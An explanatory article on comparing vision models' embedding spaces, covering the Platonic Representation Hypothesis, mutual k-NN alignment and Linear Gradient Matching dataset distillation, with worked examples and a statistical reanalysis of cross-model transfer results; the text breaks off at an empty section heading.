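# Using Distilled Datasets to Compare Vision Models' Embedding Spaces and Test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

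## What does it mean for two models to represent images in the same way?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two neural networks organise the same inputs in the same way. A network that processes images converts each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses that list for everything it does with the picture afterwards. Two networks trained on different pictures and for different goals may produce lists that differ in every entry and still largely agree on which pictures are similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this agreement rises as networks become more capable, because all of them are approaching one model of the world. Whether they are right depends heavily on how one measures agreement, and most measures compare the embeddings directly. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision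 Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) instead made artificial training images for one network and tested how useful those images were to another.

### From a photograph to a label

A 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a pineapple consists of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. DINO-v2, an image model from Meta, cuts the photograph into 256 square patches, passes them through twelve blocks of processing and outputs 768 numbers. These numbers are the photograph's embedding, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The points for all possible inputs form the model's embedding space. The embedding is useful because photographs of pineapples tend to have embeddings near one another, though no single number stands for "pineapple".

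A linear probe predicts a picture's label from its embedding, using a table of weights, W, with one row per class. For ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, W has 1,000 rows and 768 columns. If φ(x) is the embedding of picture x, the probe computes Wφ(x) by multiplying each row of W by the embedding, entry by entry, and summing the products in each row. This gives one score per class, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Training changes only W. The underlying network, called the backbone, is frozen, meaning its weights don't change.

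A probe of this kind can only divide the space with flat boundaries. If it classifies well, the backbone must already have put the classes in more or less separate regions, so probe accuracy measures the embedding and not just the classifier. Accuracy also depends somewhat on how the probe is set up. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reported 84.5% on ImageNet-1k for the model described here. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann got 83.0%, probably because they used only the last layer's output and kept the same training settings for every backbone instead of searching for the best ones.

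### Four backbones

Cazenavette and colleagues ran most of their experiments on four backbones: CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. All four are ViT-B models, or "base" size vision transformers. A standard ViT-B has twelve blocks, a width of 768 and about 86 million weights. The differences between the four therefore have little to do with size and more to do with training.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the internet. Training moved each image's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

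DINO-v2 had no text at all. Its makers gathered 142 million images and showed differently cropped views of the same picture to a "student" network and a "teacher" network, the teacher being a running average of the student's past weights. The student learned to match the teacher's output. The ViT-B version learned by imitating a finished model of 1.1 billion weights. (This copying from a large network to a small one also goes by the name of distillation, but it has nothing to do with distilled datasets.)

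Fang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *EVA-02*, hid 40% of the patches in each of 14 million images and trained the network to predict the features that a billion-weight CLIP-style model computes for the missing patches, rather than their pixels. CLIP-style models learn from captions, so captions shaped EVA-02 indirectly. MoCo-v3, the simplest of the four models, was trained by Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, on the 1.28 million ImageNet-1k training images without their labels. They cut two random crops from each image and trained the network to pick out a crop's partner from among crops of other images.

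Probes trained on all of ImageNet-1k reach 83.0% accuracy on DINO-v2, 81.7% on EVA-02, 78.7% on CLIP and 76.5% on MoCo-v3. These are good backbones, but they are not independent of one another. EVA-02 derives from a CLIP-type model, and all of MoCo-v3's training images are also in the larger ImageNet collection used for EVA-02 and in the curated sources of DINO-v2. Any agreement between two of the four could therefore come from overlapping training data or model lineage.

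### Why one cannot compare the numbers directly

Giving two models the same picture and comparing their outputs number by number, first with first and second with second, is not a reliable way to tell whether they represent images in the same way. This is true even in two dimensions. Suppose model A assigns three pictures the points in the first column below. The other columns show three ways a second model's space might differ from A's.

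| | Model A | Quarter turn | First axis stretched fivefold | Extra constant coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 1, 7) |
| Tabby cat | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (10, 1) | (2, 1, 7) |
| Lorry | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) | (5, 4) | (1, 4, 7) |
| Distance, Siamese to tabby | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Distance, Siamese to lorry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance, tabby to lorry | 3.16 | 3.16 | 5.83 | 3.16 |

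The quarter turn moves the points but keeps every distance between them the same. A probe on model A could use the rule "second coordinate above 2.5 means lorry". On the turned space the rule becomes "first coordinate below −2.5", and it sorts the pictures identically. The extra coordinate is just as harmless, although it gives the second model a third number with no counterpart in A. Real models also differ in their number of dimensions. For example, the small version of the vision transformer has 384 and the base version has 768.

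The stretch is a harder case. If both axes had grown fivefold, all distances would have grown by the same factor and each image would have kept its nearest neighbours. Because only one axis grew, the Siamese cat's nearest neighbour is now the lorry. Yet no information is lost, since dividing by five restores the original, and the probe's rule for lorries works exactly as before. Whether the two spaces count as the same depends on which differences we choose to ignore. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) includes this choice in its statement of the Platonic hypothesis, which is that models converge on a shared representation "up to some transform". It notes that alignment methods commonly allow for shifts, changes of scale, and rotations or reflections. A linear probe can in principle compensate for more than these, including uneven stretches, but an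 uneven stretch can change which images are nearest neighbours.

The usual solution is to compare the relations between pictures instead of their positions. Researchers give both models the same n pictures and, for each model, record how similar its vectors are for every pair in an n-by-n table. The two tables are the same size even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and its kernel as the table of inner products, K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where the inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. The inner product for the two cats in model A is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, and after the quarter turn it is still (−1)×(−1) + 1×2 = 3. They define alignment as any measure of how similar two kernels are.

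### Mutual nearest neighbours

The measure that Huh and colleagues chose for their own experiments is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mutual k-NN. For each input i, let A(i) be the set of the k other inputs that lie nearest to it in model A's space, and B(i) the corresponding set in model B's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) · Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k, summed over i = 1, …, n.

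The score runs from 0, when no input has any of the same neighbours in both models, to 1, when every input has exactly the same neighbours in both. For example, suppose two models each place six pictures on a line, so that each embedding is a single number, and k = 2.

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | 0 | 5 | Siamese, husky | Siamese, husky | 2 |
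| Siamese cat | 1 | 6 | tabby, husky | tabby, lorry | 1 |
| Husky | 3 | 2 | wolf, Siamese | wolf, tabby | 1 |
| Wolf | 4.5 | 0 | husky, Siamese | husky, tabby | 1 |
| Lorry | 10 | 9.5 | bus, wolf | bus, Siamese | 1 |
| Bus | 11 | 11 | lorry, wolf | lorry, Siamese | 1 |

The pictures share 7 neighbours out of a possible 12, so the score is 0.58. Two unrelated models would also score fairly high, because accidental overlap is common with so few pictures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score for independent embeddings is k/(n − 1), which here is 2/5, or 0.4. Huh and colleagues compared vision models using k = 10 and 1,000 images, where the chance level is about 0.01.

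The score also depends on k. Both models in the example agree on every picture's nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 they would score a perfect 1. The score depends on which pictures are nearest, but not on how far away they are. Moving the lorry and the bus in model A from 10 and 11 to 1,000 and 1,001 would change nothing in the neighbour columns. Huh and colleagues regard this as a merit. A stricter measure would also require the models to agree on how far apart an orange and Bill Gates should be, and they doubt that such comparisons between unrelated things are critical.

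It is less clear what counts as a high score. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports a highest score of about 0.16 between image models and language models. The paper leaves open whether this means strong alignment, with noise accounting for the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues argue that the embedding spaces of neural networks become more alike even when the networks differ in training goal, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text), and that they converge on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like these shadows, and networks learn better and better representations of the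 reality that casts them.

The hypothesis contains three claims, and each could be true while the next is false:

- Different networks represent data alike, to a degree that chance does not explain.
- The likeness increases as networks become more capable.
- The networks are approaching the structure of the world, and not merely one another.

Networks might share a fixed set of simple features, such as edge detectors, and grow no more alike after that. Or they might grow steadily more alike because laboratories copy each other's designs and train on the same web pages, in which case the similarity would reflect the conventions of the web and of the field. Huh and colleagues list researchers' shared preferences and hardware limits as possible causes of convergence. They also borrow the term "Anna Karenina scenario" for the case where all well-performing networks represent the world in the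 same way, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Their own hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects reality.

They give "statistical model of reality" an exact form, offered as one candidate among several. Imagine the world as a sequence of separate events, each of which leaves exactly one image and exactly one sentence, with nothing lost. A contrastive learner (MoCo-v3 and CLIP belong to this family) learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the inner product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant,

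log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. It is large when a and b turn up together more often than coincidence would allow. Because events, images and sentences match one to one, the quantity comes out the same for two events, for their two images and for their two sentences. An image model and a language model would therefore end with the same kernel, although neither had any of the other's data. Real observations do lose information, and Huh and colleagues concede that the proof does not strictly cover them. No caption conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech".

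The claim about reality has drawn the most philosophical criticism. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. It argues that representations could not converge to the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not a representation. The formula above partly answers this objection, since a kernel can exactly match a table of pairwise statistics, though only in the idealised world.

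*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a harder objection, based on what philosophers of mind call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to both wolves and snowy backgrounds, it is unclear what makes it a representation of wolves rather than of wolves-or-snow. Two models with the same confusion would have the same neighbours, and so a perfect mutual k-NN score. Comparing models with one another can therefore support the claims that their representations are alike and becoming more alike, but the claim about reality needs evidence from outside the models. Gröger and colleagues defend a weaker thesis, which they call Aristotelian, that models come to share only local neighbourhoods.

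The answer matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, because they usually study one network at a time. Some of their findings seem to carry over to other networks. Huh and colleagues point to earlier work on "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They found that the rewritten embeddings often align better across models than the originals do. If this holds widely, researchers could use a catalogue of features compiled for DINO-v2 as a first draft for EVA-02, and a fault found in one model would be worth looking for in the other. These uses don't depend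 on the claim about reality, because mistakes that the models share would carry over just as well.

Researchers can use distilled datasets to compare how two models represent images. For a source model A, they optimise one synthetic image per class so that a linear probe trained only on A's embeddings of these images classifies real photographs well. For DINO-v2 and ImageNet-1k, Cazenavette and colleagues reached 75.0% accuracy with 1,000 such images, against 83.0% with the full 1.3 million photographs. Researchers then train a new probe on a target model B's embeddings of the same images and test it on real photographs, which gives the cross-model accuracy. If B arranges the classes much as A does, images that distinguish the classes well for A should also do so for B. If the images depend on some peculiarity of A, the probe on B should do badly.

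## How is a large dataset distilled into one image per class for a frozen model?

Replacing a large training set with a few synthetic images is an idea from Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Wang and colleagues adjusted the images. From starting weights θ₀, one training step on synthetic images x̃ gives new weights

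θ₁ = θ₀ − η · ∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀).

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that is high when the network classifies badly, and η is the step size. Each entry of the gradient ∇ℓ corresponds to one weight and gives the change in the loss for a small increase in that weight. Since θ₁ depends on the pixels of x̃, we can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss of θ₁ on the real data, and alter the pixels to lower it. Training on ten images, one per handwritten digit, raised a small network's accuracy on MNIST from 13% to 94%, compared with 99% for training on all 60,000 images. But those ten images worked only with one particular set of starting weights, and they looked like noise. For networks with random starting weights, 100 images gave about 80% accuracy.

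### From whole networks to a linear probe

Differentiating through many training steps takes a lot of computation. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, avoided this by adjusting the synthetic images so that their gradients matched those of real images. If the gradients are the same at every step, training on either set follows the same path. They matched the gradients of every layer and repeated the procedure over many random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, training on one synthetic image per class gave 28.3% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for one random photograph per class and 84.8% for the full set.

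Small mismatches at each step can add up over a long training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore matched longer stretches. They trained many networks on real data and saved the weights after every pass through it. They then optimised the synthetic images so that N training steps on them, from a saved point θ*ₜ, would end close to where M steps on real data had ended:

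loss = ‖θ̂ₜ₊ₙ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖² / ‖θ*ₜ − θ*ₜ₊ₘ‖²,

where θ̂ₜ₊ₙ and θ*ₜ₊ₘ are the weights after the N synthetic and the M real steps. This raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 46.3%. Harder data still defeated it: on Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, one image per class gave 8.8% against 37.6% for the full set. Zhao and Bilen (2023), in *Dataset Condensation With Distribution Matching*, reduced the cost by matching the distributions of features in many sampled embedding spaces.

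Nearly all of this work was about training networks from scratch. A network with random weights has to learn from the synthetic images both how to extract useful features and how to tell the classes apart, and it can hardly learn both from a few images. In an early exception, Wang and colleagues also adapted AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, to classify 200 species of bird. They got 38.8% accuracy with one synthetic image per species, compared with 41.2% with the full dataset.

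With a frozen backbone, only the second task remains. For ImageNet-1k and a ViT-B, training changes only the 768,000 numbers in the probe W. The probe's loss has no suboptimal local minima, so its starting weights matter much less than those of a deep network. The probe's gradient also takes little compute once the embeddings are available, whereas *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025), a survey, lists the compute needed to calculate and match gradients for large models among the main limits of gradient matching. Distilling data to train the backbone itself, as *Dataset Distillation via Knowledge Distillation* does, is a different and harder problem.

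### One iteration of Linear Gradient Matching

Linear Gradient Matching (LGM) is the method that Cazenavette and colleagues introduced in 2025 for frozen backbones. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a new probe W at random.
2. Pass a batch of real photographs and a batch of synthetic images through the backbone φ, and multiply the embeddings by W to get a score z for each class.
3. Convert each image's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
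4. Compute the cross-entropy loss of each batch, which is the average of −log p for the correct class.
5. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to W, and measure the angle between the two gradients.
6. Change the pixels of the synthetic images so that the angle shrinks.

In symbols, with CE for cross-entropy, X for images and Y for their labels, the two losses are

ℓ_real = CE(Wφ(X_real), Y_real) and ℓ_syn = CE(Wφ(X_syn), Y_syn),

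and the quantity to minimise, which the paper calls the meta loss, is

L_meta = 1 − cos( vec(∂ℓ_real/∂W), vec(∂ℓ_syn/∂W) ).

The operation vec turns a table of numbers into one long list. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so L_meta runs from 0 to 2. L_meta doesn't depend on the magnitude of either gradient.

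The gradient itself has a simple form, which Xia, Du and colleagues (2026) write out in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*. For a batch of B images,

∂ℓ/∂W = (1/B) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where pᵢ lists the probabilities for image i, and yᵢ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Each image thus adds a scaled copy of its own embedding to every row of the gradient. The scale is the error in the probability for that row's class.

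Step 6 uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives backwards through a network, layer by layer. The derivatives pass from the meta loss through the gradient formula, the probe and all twelve blocks of the backbone to the pixels. This calculation uses the backbone's weights but does not change them.

Accounts of step 1 differ. The main text of the LGM paper draws each entry of W from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its appendix instead uses the default of the software library PyTorch, which for a 768-number embedding draws values uniformly between about −0.036 and 0.036, and adds a constant term per class. Xia and colleagues describe LGM with a standard deviation of 0.01. An untrained probe with small weights gives all classes similar probabilities, whereas one with a standard deviation of 1 would often give nearly all the probability to an arbitrary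 class, and its gradients would be quite different. The appendix describes the implementation, so the published results probably used the small weights.

### A step by hand

Suppose there are two classes, cat and lorry, and embeddings have two dimensions. The real batch is the tabby cat at (2, 1) and the lorry at (1, 4) from model A in the earlier example. The synthetic cat starts at (1, 2) and the synthetic lorry at (2, 2). The random probe has rows (0.1, 0.2) for cat and (0.3, −0.1) for lorry.

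The real tabby gets a cat score of 0.1×2 + 0.2×1 = 0.4 and a lorry score of 0.3×2 − 0.1×1 = 0.5. Softmax turns these into a cat probability of 0.475. The correct value is 1, so the error is −0.525, and the tabby contributes −0.525 × (2, 1) to the cat row of the gradient. The same calculation gives the other images' contributions.

| Image | Embedding | Cat score | Lorry score | Probability of cat | Error | Contribution to cat row |
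|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cat | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.475 | −0.525 | (−1.05, −0.52) |
| Real lorry | (1, 4) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | (0.73, 2.92) |
| Synthetic cat | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.599 | −0.401 | (−0.40, −0.80) |
| Synthetic lorry | (2, 2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.550 | 0.550 | (1.10, 1.10) |

Averaging over each batch gives a cat row of (−0.16, 1.20) for the real images and (0.35, 0.15) for the synthetic ones. With only two classes, the lorry row is always the cat row with its signs reversed, so leaving it out doesn't change the cosine. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.27 and the meta loss is 0.73.

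Training moves weights against the gradient. Training on the real batch would therefore make a high second coordinate lower the probe's score for "cat", which is right because that coordinate separates cats from lorries here. Training on the synthetic batch would make the probe rely mostly on the first coordinate, which is wrong.

A gradient descent step of size 1 on the meta loss moves the synthetic cat embedding from (1, 2) to (1.11, 1.66) and the lorry embedding from (2, 2) to (1.66, 2.74), both towards their real counterparts. The synthetic gradient's cat row is now (0.28, 0.49), its cosine with the real one is 0.80, and the meta loss has dropped to 0.20. The actual method changes pixels instead of embeddings, so it can reach only the embeddings that some change to the image produces. The next iteration uses a new probe and new real photographs, which prevents the images from being fitted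 to just one W.

### Keeping the images from overfitting

An image contains almost 200 times as many numbers as its embedding, so many different images have nearly the same embedding. Some look like objects and others like static. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that optimising pixels to excite part of a network tends to produce static, full of fine patterns that the network responds to strongly but that never occur in photographs. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

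Such patterns are a serious problem when comparing models because they can depend on the source model's weights. In that case, they are useless to another model, even if the two models represent real photographs in much the same way. LGM uses three techniques to counter them.

**The image pyramid.** LGM stores each synthetic image as nine smaller and larger images, P₁ to P₂₅₆, with sides of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 pixels. To produce the actual picture, it enlarges all nine to 256 by 256, adds them up and squeezes the result into the valid range of pixel values:

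X = sigmoid( Σᵣ resize₂₅₆(Pᵣ) ).

(The appendix replaces the sigmoid with ½ + ½ tanh, which is the same curve with its input doubled.) The finest level could express any image on its own, so the pyramid doesn't limit which images are possible, but it does change how the optimisation reaches them. Changing one number in a coarse level shifts the colour of a whole region, so broad shapes form quickly, while fine patterns can build up only in the finest levels. Olah and colleagues explain that, in general, reparameterising the image changes which direction is steepest but not where the minima are.

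LGM also starts each class as a single flat colour and adds a new level every 200 iterations, reaching the 256-pixel level at iteration 1,600. The pyramid comes from *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), which used it to turn CLIP embeddings back into pictures. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise, while the pyramid, combined with random shifts and added noise, produced recognisable scenes such as an erupting volcano.

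**Decorrelated colours.** In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together because much of their variation is in brightness. LGM optimises three channels without this correlation, then converts them to ordinary colours with a fixed linear formula. Olah and colleagues derived such a formula by measuring colour correlations in a set of training images. This step is meant to keep the source model's colour preferences out of the distilled image. Without it, the distilled pineapple is oversaturated and has patches of blue.

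**Repeated augmentation.** Before each synthetic image enters the backbone, LGM flips it at random, crops and resizes a random part, and adds random noise. These changes disrupt patterns that work only when every pixel is in its exact place. The operations must be differentiable so that derivatives can pass back through them to the pixels. The survey *Dataset Distillation: A Comprehensive Review* (2023) describes an earlier form of the technique, which applied the same random transformation to real and synthetic images within an iteration.

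In each iteration, LGM makes ten differently transformed copies of each synthetic image, or three for ImageNet-1k, and computes the synthetic gradient from all of them together. One crop of a bird might supply the beak and another the wing, so no single copy has to contain everything. Of the three techniques, this augmentation affects accuracy the most.

### Settings and cost

Cazenavette and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations for each dataset and backbone, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.002. Each iteration used as many real images as there were augmented copies. For ImageNet-1k, that means 3,000 real images per iteration and 15 million over the whole run, or almost twelve passes through the dataset.

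Distilling ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, took about 3 hours on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. ImageNet-1k took about 12 hours on four H200s. Xia and colleagues report that LGM needs 80 minutes and 165 GB of GPU memory for ImageNet-100 with EVA-02. Much of that memory holds the backbone's intermediate values, which have to stay available for every augmented copy until backpropagation is finished.

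Training a probe on the distilled images takes a few minutes, while training one on all of ImageNet-1k can take up to a day. But making the images also takes time, so distillation doesn't save time for someone who needs only one probe, though it could for someone who trains many. The time saved doesn't matter when the images are used to compare models.

### Accuracy on the source model

To test a distilled set, Cazenavette and colleagues trained a fresh probe on it for up to 1,000 passes, with the same kinds of augmentation, and measured its accuracy on real test photographs. They stopped early if test accuracy had not improved for 50 passes. Using the test set to decide when to stop probably inflates the measured accuracy slightly, but the baselines had the same advantage.

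The baselines also consist of one image per class, but a real one. "Random" is any photograph of the class, averaged over ten draws. "Centroid" is the photograph whose embedding lies closest to the average embedding of its class. "Neighbour" is the photograph closest to the distilled image. These are the test accuracies on ImageNet-1k, in per cent, where the backbone that served for making or choosing the images is also the one under the probe:

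| Training images | CLIP | DINO-v2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 63.0 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 67.9 |
| Centroid | 53.9 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| Neighbour | 38.8 | 67.7 | 49.9 | 56.4 | 53.2 |
| Random | 31.7 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| All 1.3 million | 78.7 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 80.0 |

Distilled images beat every baseline on every backbone. The DINO-v2 probe reaches 75.0% after training on a single labelled image per class, as Cazenavette and colleagues note, but the optimisation that produced those images used the labels of the entire training set.

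Much of the 75% is also due to the backbone. DINO-v2 already reaches 50.3% with a random photograph of each class and 69.5% with a well-chosen one, so distillation adds 5.5 points over careful selection. It adds 12.2 points for EVA-02 and 9.1 for CLIP.

The neighbour baseline replaces each distilled image with its nearest real neighbour. This lowers accuracy by 14.7 points on average and leaves it below that of the centroids, so distillation does more than find a good photograph. When Cazenavette and colleagues plotted DINO-v2's embeddings of ten kinds of fruit in two dimensions, most of the distilled images lay at the edge of their class or outside it. They suspect that distillation gives an image more of the features that distinguish its class than any ordinary photograph contains. The meta loss may also contribute, because it depends on the gradient's direction and not its length, and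 so doesn't keep an image near the centre of its class.

If that explanation is right, distillation should help most where classes are hard to tell apart. Cazenavette and colleagues tested this on Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). The table shows averages over the four backbones.

| Training images | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-1k | Stanford Dogs | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
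| Distilled | 87.2 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| Centroid | 80.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 55.7 |
| Neighbour | 77.4 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 49.2 |
| Random | 64.3 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.3 |
| Full dataset | 92.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 73.8 |
| Distilled minus centroid | 6.6 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 10.5 |

Distilled images beat the centroids by a wider margin on dogs and birds. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail that a distilled image can hold, whereas a single photograph of a terrier is unlikely to show everything that distinguishes it from a dozen similar breeds. But there was also more room for improvement on these datasets, because the centroids fall further short of the full dataset. Distillation closes 54% of that gap on Stanford Dogs, 58% on CUB-200 and 54% on ImageNet-100. It closes 40% on ImageNet-1k, perhaps because memory and data loading limited that run to three augmented copies per image, or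 because ImageNet-1k has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100. The evidence that distillation has a special advantage with similar classes is therefore weak, although its advantage over real photographs is large on all four datasets.

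## How well does a distilled dataset predict the similarity of two models?

Images distilled for one backbone also work on others, though not as well. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled ImageNet-1k once with each of their four backbones, then tested each set of 1,000 images on the other three, for a total of twelve transfers. They report that accuracy in these transfers is "strongly correlated" with the mutual k-NN score of the two models. They don't give a correlation coefficient, but they publish the numbers needed to calculate one.

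### Twelve transfers

This comparison uses a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training, in place of the trained linear probe. The target model embeds the 1,000 distilled images and a real test photograph. The classifier then predicts the class of the distilled image whose embedding makes the smallest angle with the photograph's embedding. With one image per class, this is equivalent to a linear probe whose weights for each class are the embedding of that class's distilled image, scaled to length 1. Unlike a trained probe, the nearest-neighbour classifier can't give some dimensions more weight than others, so its predictions depend more directly on where the images lie in the target model's embedding space.

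Cazenavette and colleagues then normalised each accuracy, apparently by dividing it by an unspecified reference accuracy for the target model. Each table cell gives the normalised accuracy in per cent, with the two models' mutual k-NN score in brackets.

| Source model | Target CLIP | Target DINO-v2 | Target EVA-02 | Target MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 69.5 (0.21) | 72.3 (0.26) | 46.6 (0.18) |
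| DINO-v2 | 77.2 (0.21) | – | 95.5 (0.39) | 91.7 (0.31) |
| EVA-02 | 66.1 (0.26) | 86.1 (0.39) | – | 70.2 (0.30) |
| MoCo-v3 | 57.2 (0.18) | 87.4 (0.31) | 76.8 (0.30) | – |

Distilled datasets transfer best from DINO-v2 to EVA-02, the two models with the highest mutual k-NN score, and worst from CLIP to MoCo-v3, the two with the lowest.

### How strong is the correlation?

The usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line is Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1. If aᵢ is the mutual k-NN score for transfer i, tᵢ is its normalised accuracy, and ā and t̄ are the averages, then

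r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ).

The correlation calculated from the published figures is r = 0.83 over the twelve transfers. But this counts every mutual k-NN score twice, because the score is the same in both directions. Averaging the two directions leaves six pairs of models and raises r slightly to 0.86. The two measures rank the six pairs in the same order, except that CLIP is closer to EVA-02 than to DINO-v2 by mutual k-NN, while its average transfer is better with DINO-v2.

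Six points don't determine a correlation very precisely. The standard way to get a 95% interval is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which here gives 1.30. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.58 for six points, so the interval for z is 0.17 to 2.43. Converting back gives a 95% interval for r of 0.17 to 0.98.

Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the six pairs as independent when each model appears in three of them. If distillation with CLIP had gone badly for some technical reason, three of the six averages would have dropped together.

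A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling whole models instead of pairs. It keeps the transfer results fixed and reassigns the four model names in the mutual k-NN table in all 24 possible ways. If the match between the tables is a coincidence, many of the wrong assignments should fit about as well as the right one. Only one does. Exchanging DINO-v2 and EVA-02 gives an r of 0.87, compared with 0.86 for the right assignment. Two of the 24 assignments, including the right one, therefore fit at least as well as the published result, which gives a p-value of 0.08. With four models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or 0.04, so even a perfect match would barely have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. A fifth model would raise the number of assignments to 120 and allow a lower p-value.

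The result also depends a good deal on CLIP. Cazenavette and colleagues single out CLIP and MoCo-v3 as an outlier pair that transfers poorly, possibly because the two models are poorly aligned. Without that pair, r over the remaining five pair averages is 0.77. Without CLIP, only three pairs remain and r is 0.64, which is almost no evidence either way. "Strongly correlated" is a fair description of the twelve published numbers, but they do not yet measure how closely transfer follows mutual k-NN among vision models in general.

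### Comparing along the rows and down the columns

Cazenavette and colleagues point out that transfer performance and mutual k-NN follow similar trends within each row. Each row has one source model, and the same 1,000 images are used with three target models. In all four rows, ranking the targets by transfer performance gives the same order as ranking them by mutual k-NN. For instance, MoCo-v3's images work best on DINO-v2, then EVA-02, then CLIP, and its mutual k-NN scores with those models are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.18, respectively.

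The rankings are far from independent, so the probability of four perfect matches by chance is not simply (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Ranking the targets in the same order for every source (EVA-02, DINO-v2, MoCo-v3, CLIP, from best to worst) gets three of the four rows right without considering how similar any two models are. It fails only for MoCo-v3's images, which do better on DINO-v2 than on EVA-02. Mutual k-NN gets that row right by a margin of 0.01.

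The columns agree less well. A column holds the target fixed and asks which source made the most useful images for it. Here transfer and mutual k-NN give the same ranking for EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 but not for the other two:

- CLIP is closer to EVA-02 (0.26) than to DINO-v2 (0.21), but its accuracy is 77.2 with DINO-v2's images and 66.1 with EVA-02's.
- DINO-v2 is closer to EVA-02 (0.39) than to MoCo-v3 (0.31), but MoCo-v3's images do slightly better on it, with 87.4 against 86.1.

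In both cases, EVA-02's images do worse than its mutual k-NN scores suggest. A fixed order of sources (DINO-v2, EVA-02, MoCo-v3, CLIP) matches three of the four columns, one more than mutual k-NN.

To check how much of the agreement concerns single models rather than particular pairs, we can give each model one number for how well it matches other models in general, then predict each pair's score by adding its two models' numbers. The best-fitting numbers explain 96% of the variation in the mutual k-NN scores, and a separate set of four explains 93% of the variation in the averaged transfer results. The parts of the scores that the two fits leave unexplained are only weakly correlated (0.27). This doesn't show that pairs are unimportant, because four adjustable numbers will fit any six scores fairly well. The data mostly support the more modest claim that, by both measures, CLIP is the least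 similar to the other models, and DINO-v2 and EVA-02 have more in common with the rest.

### Results with a trained linear probe

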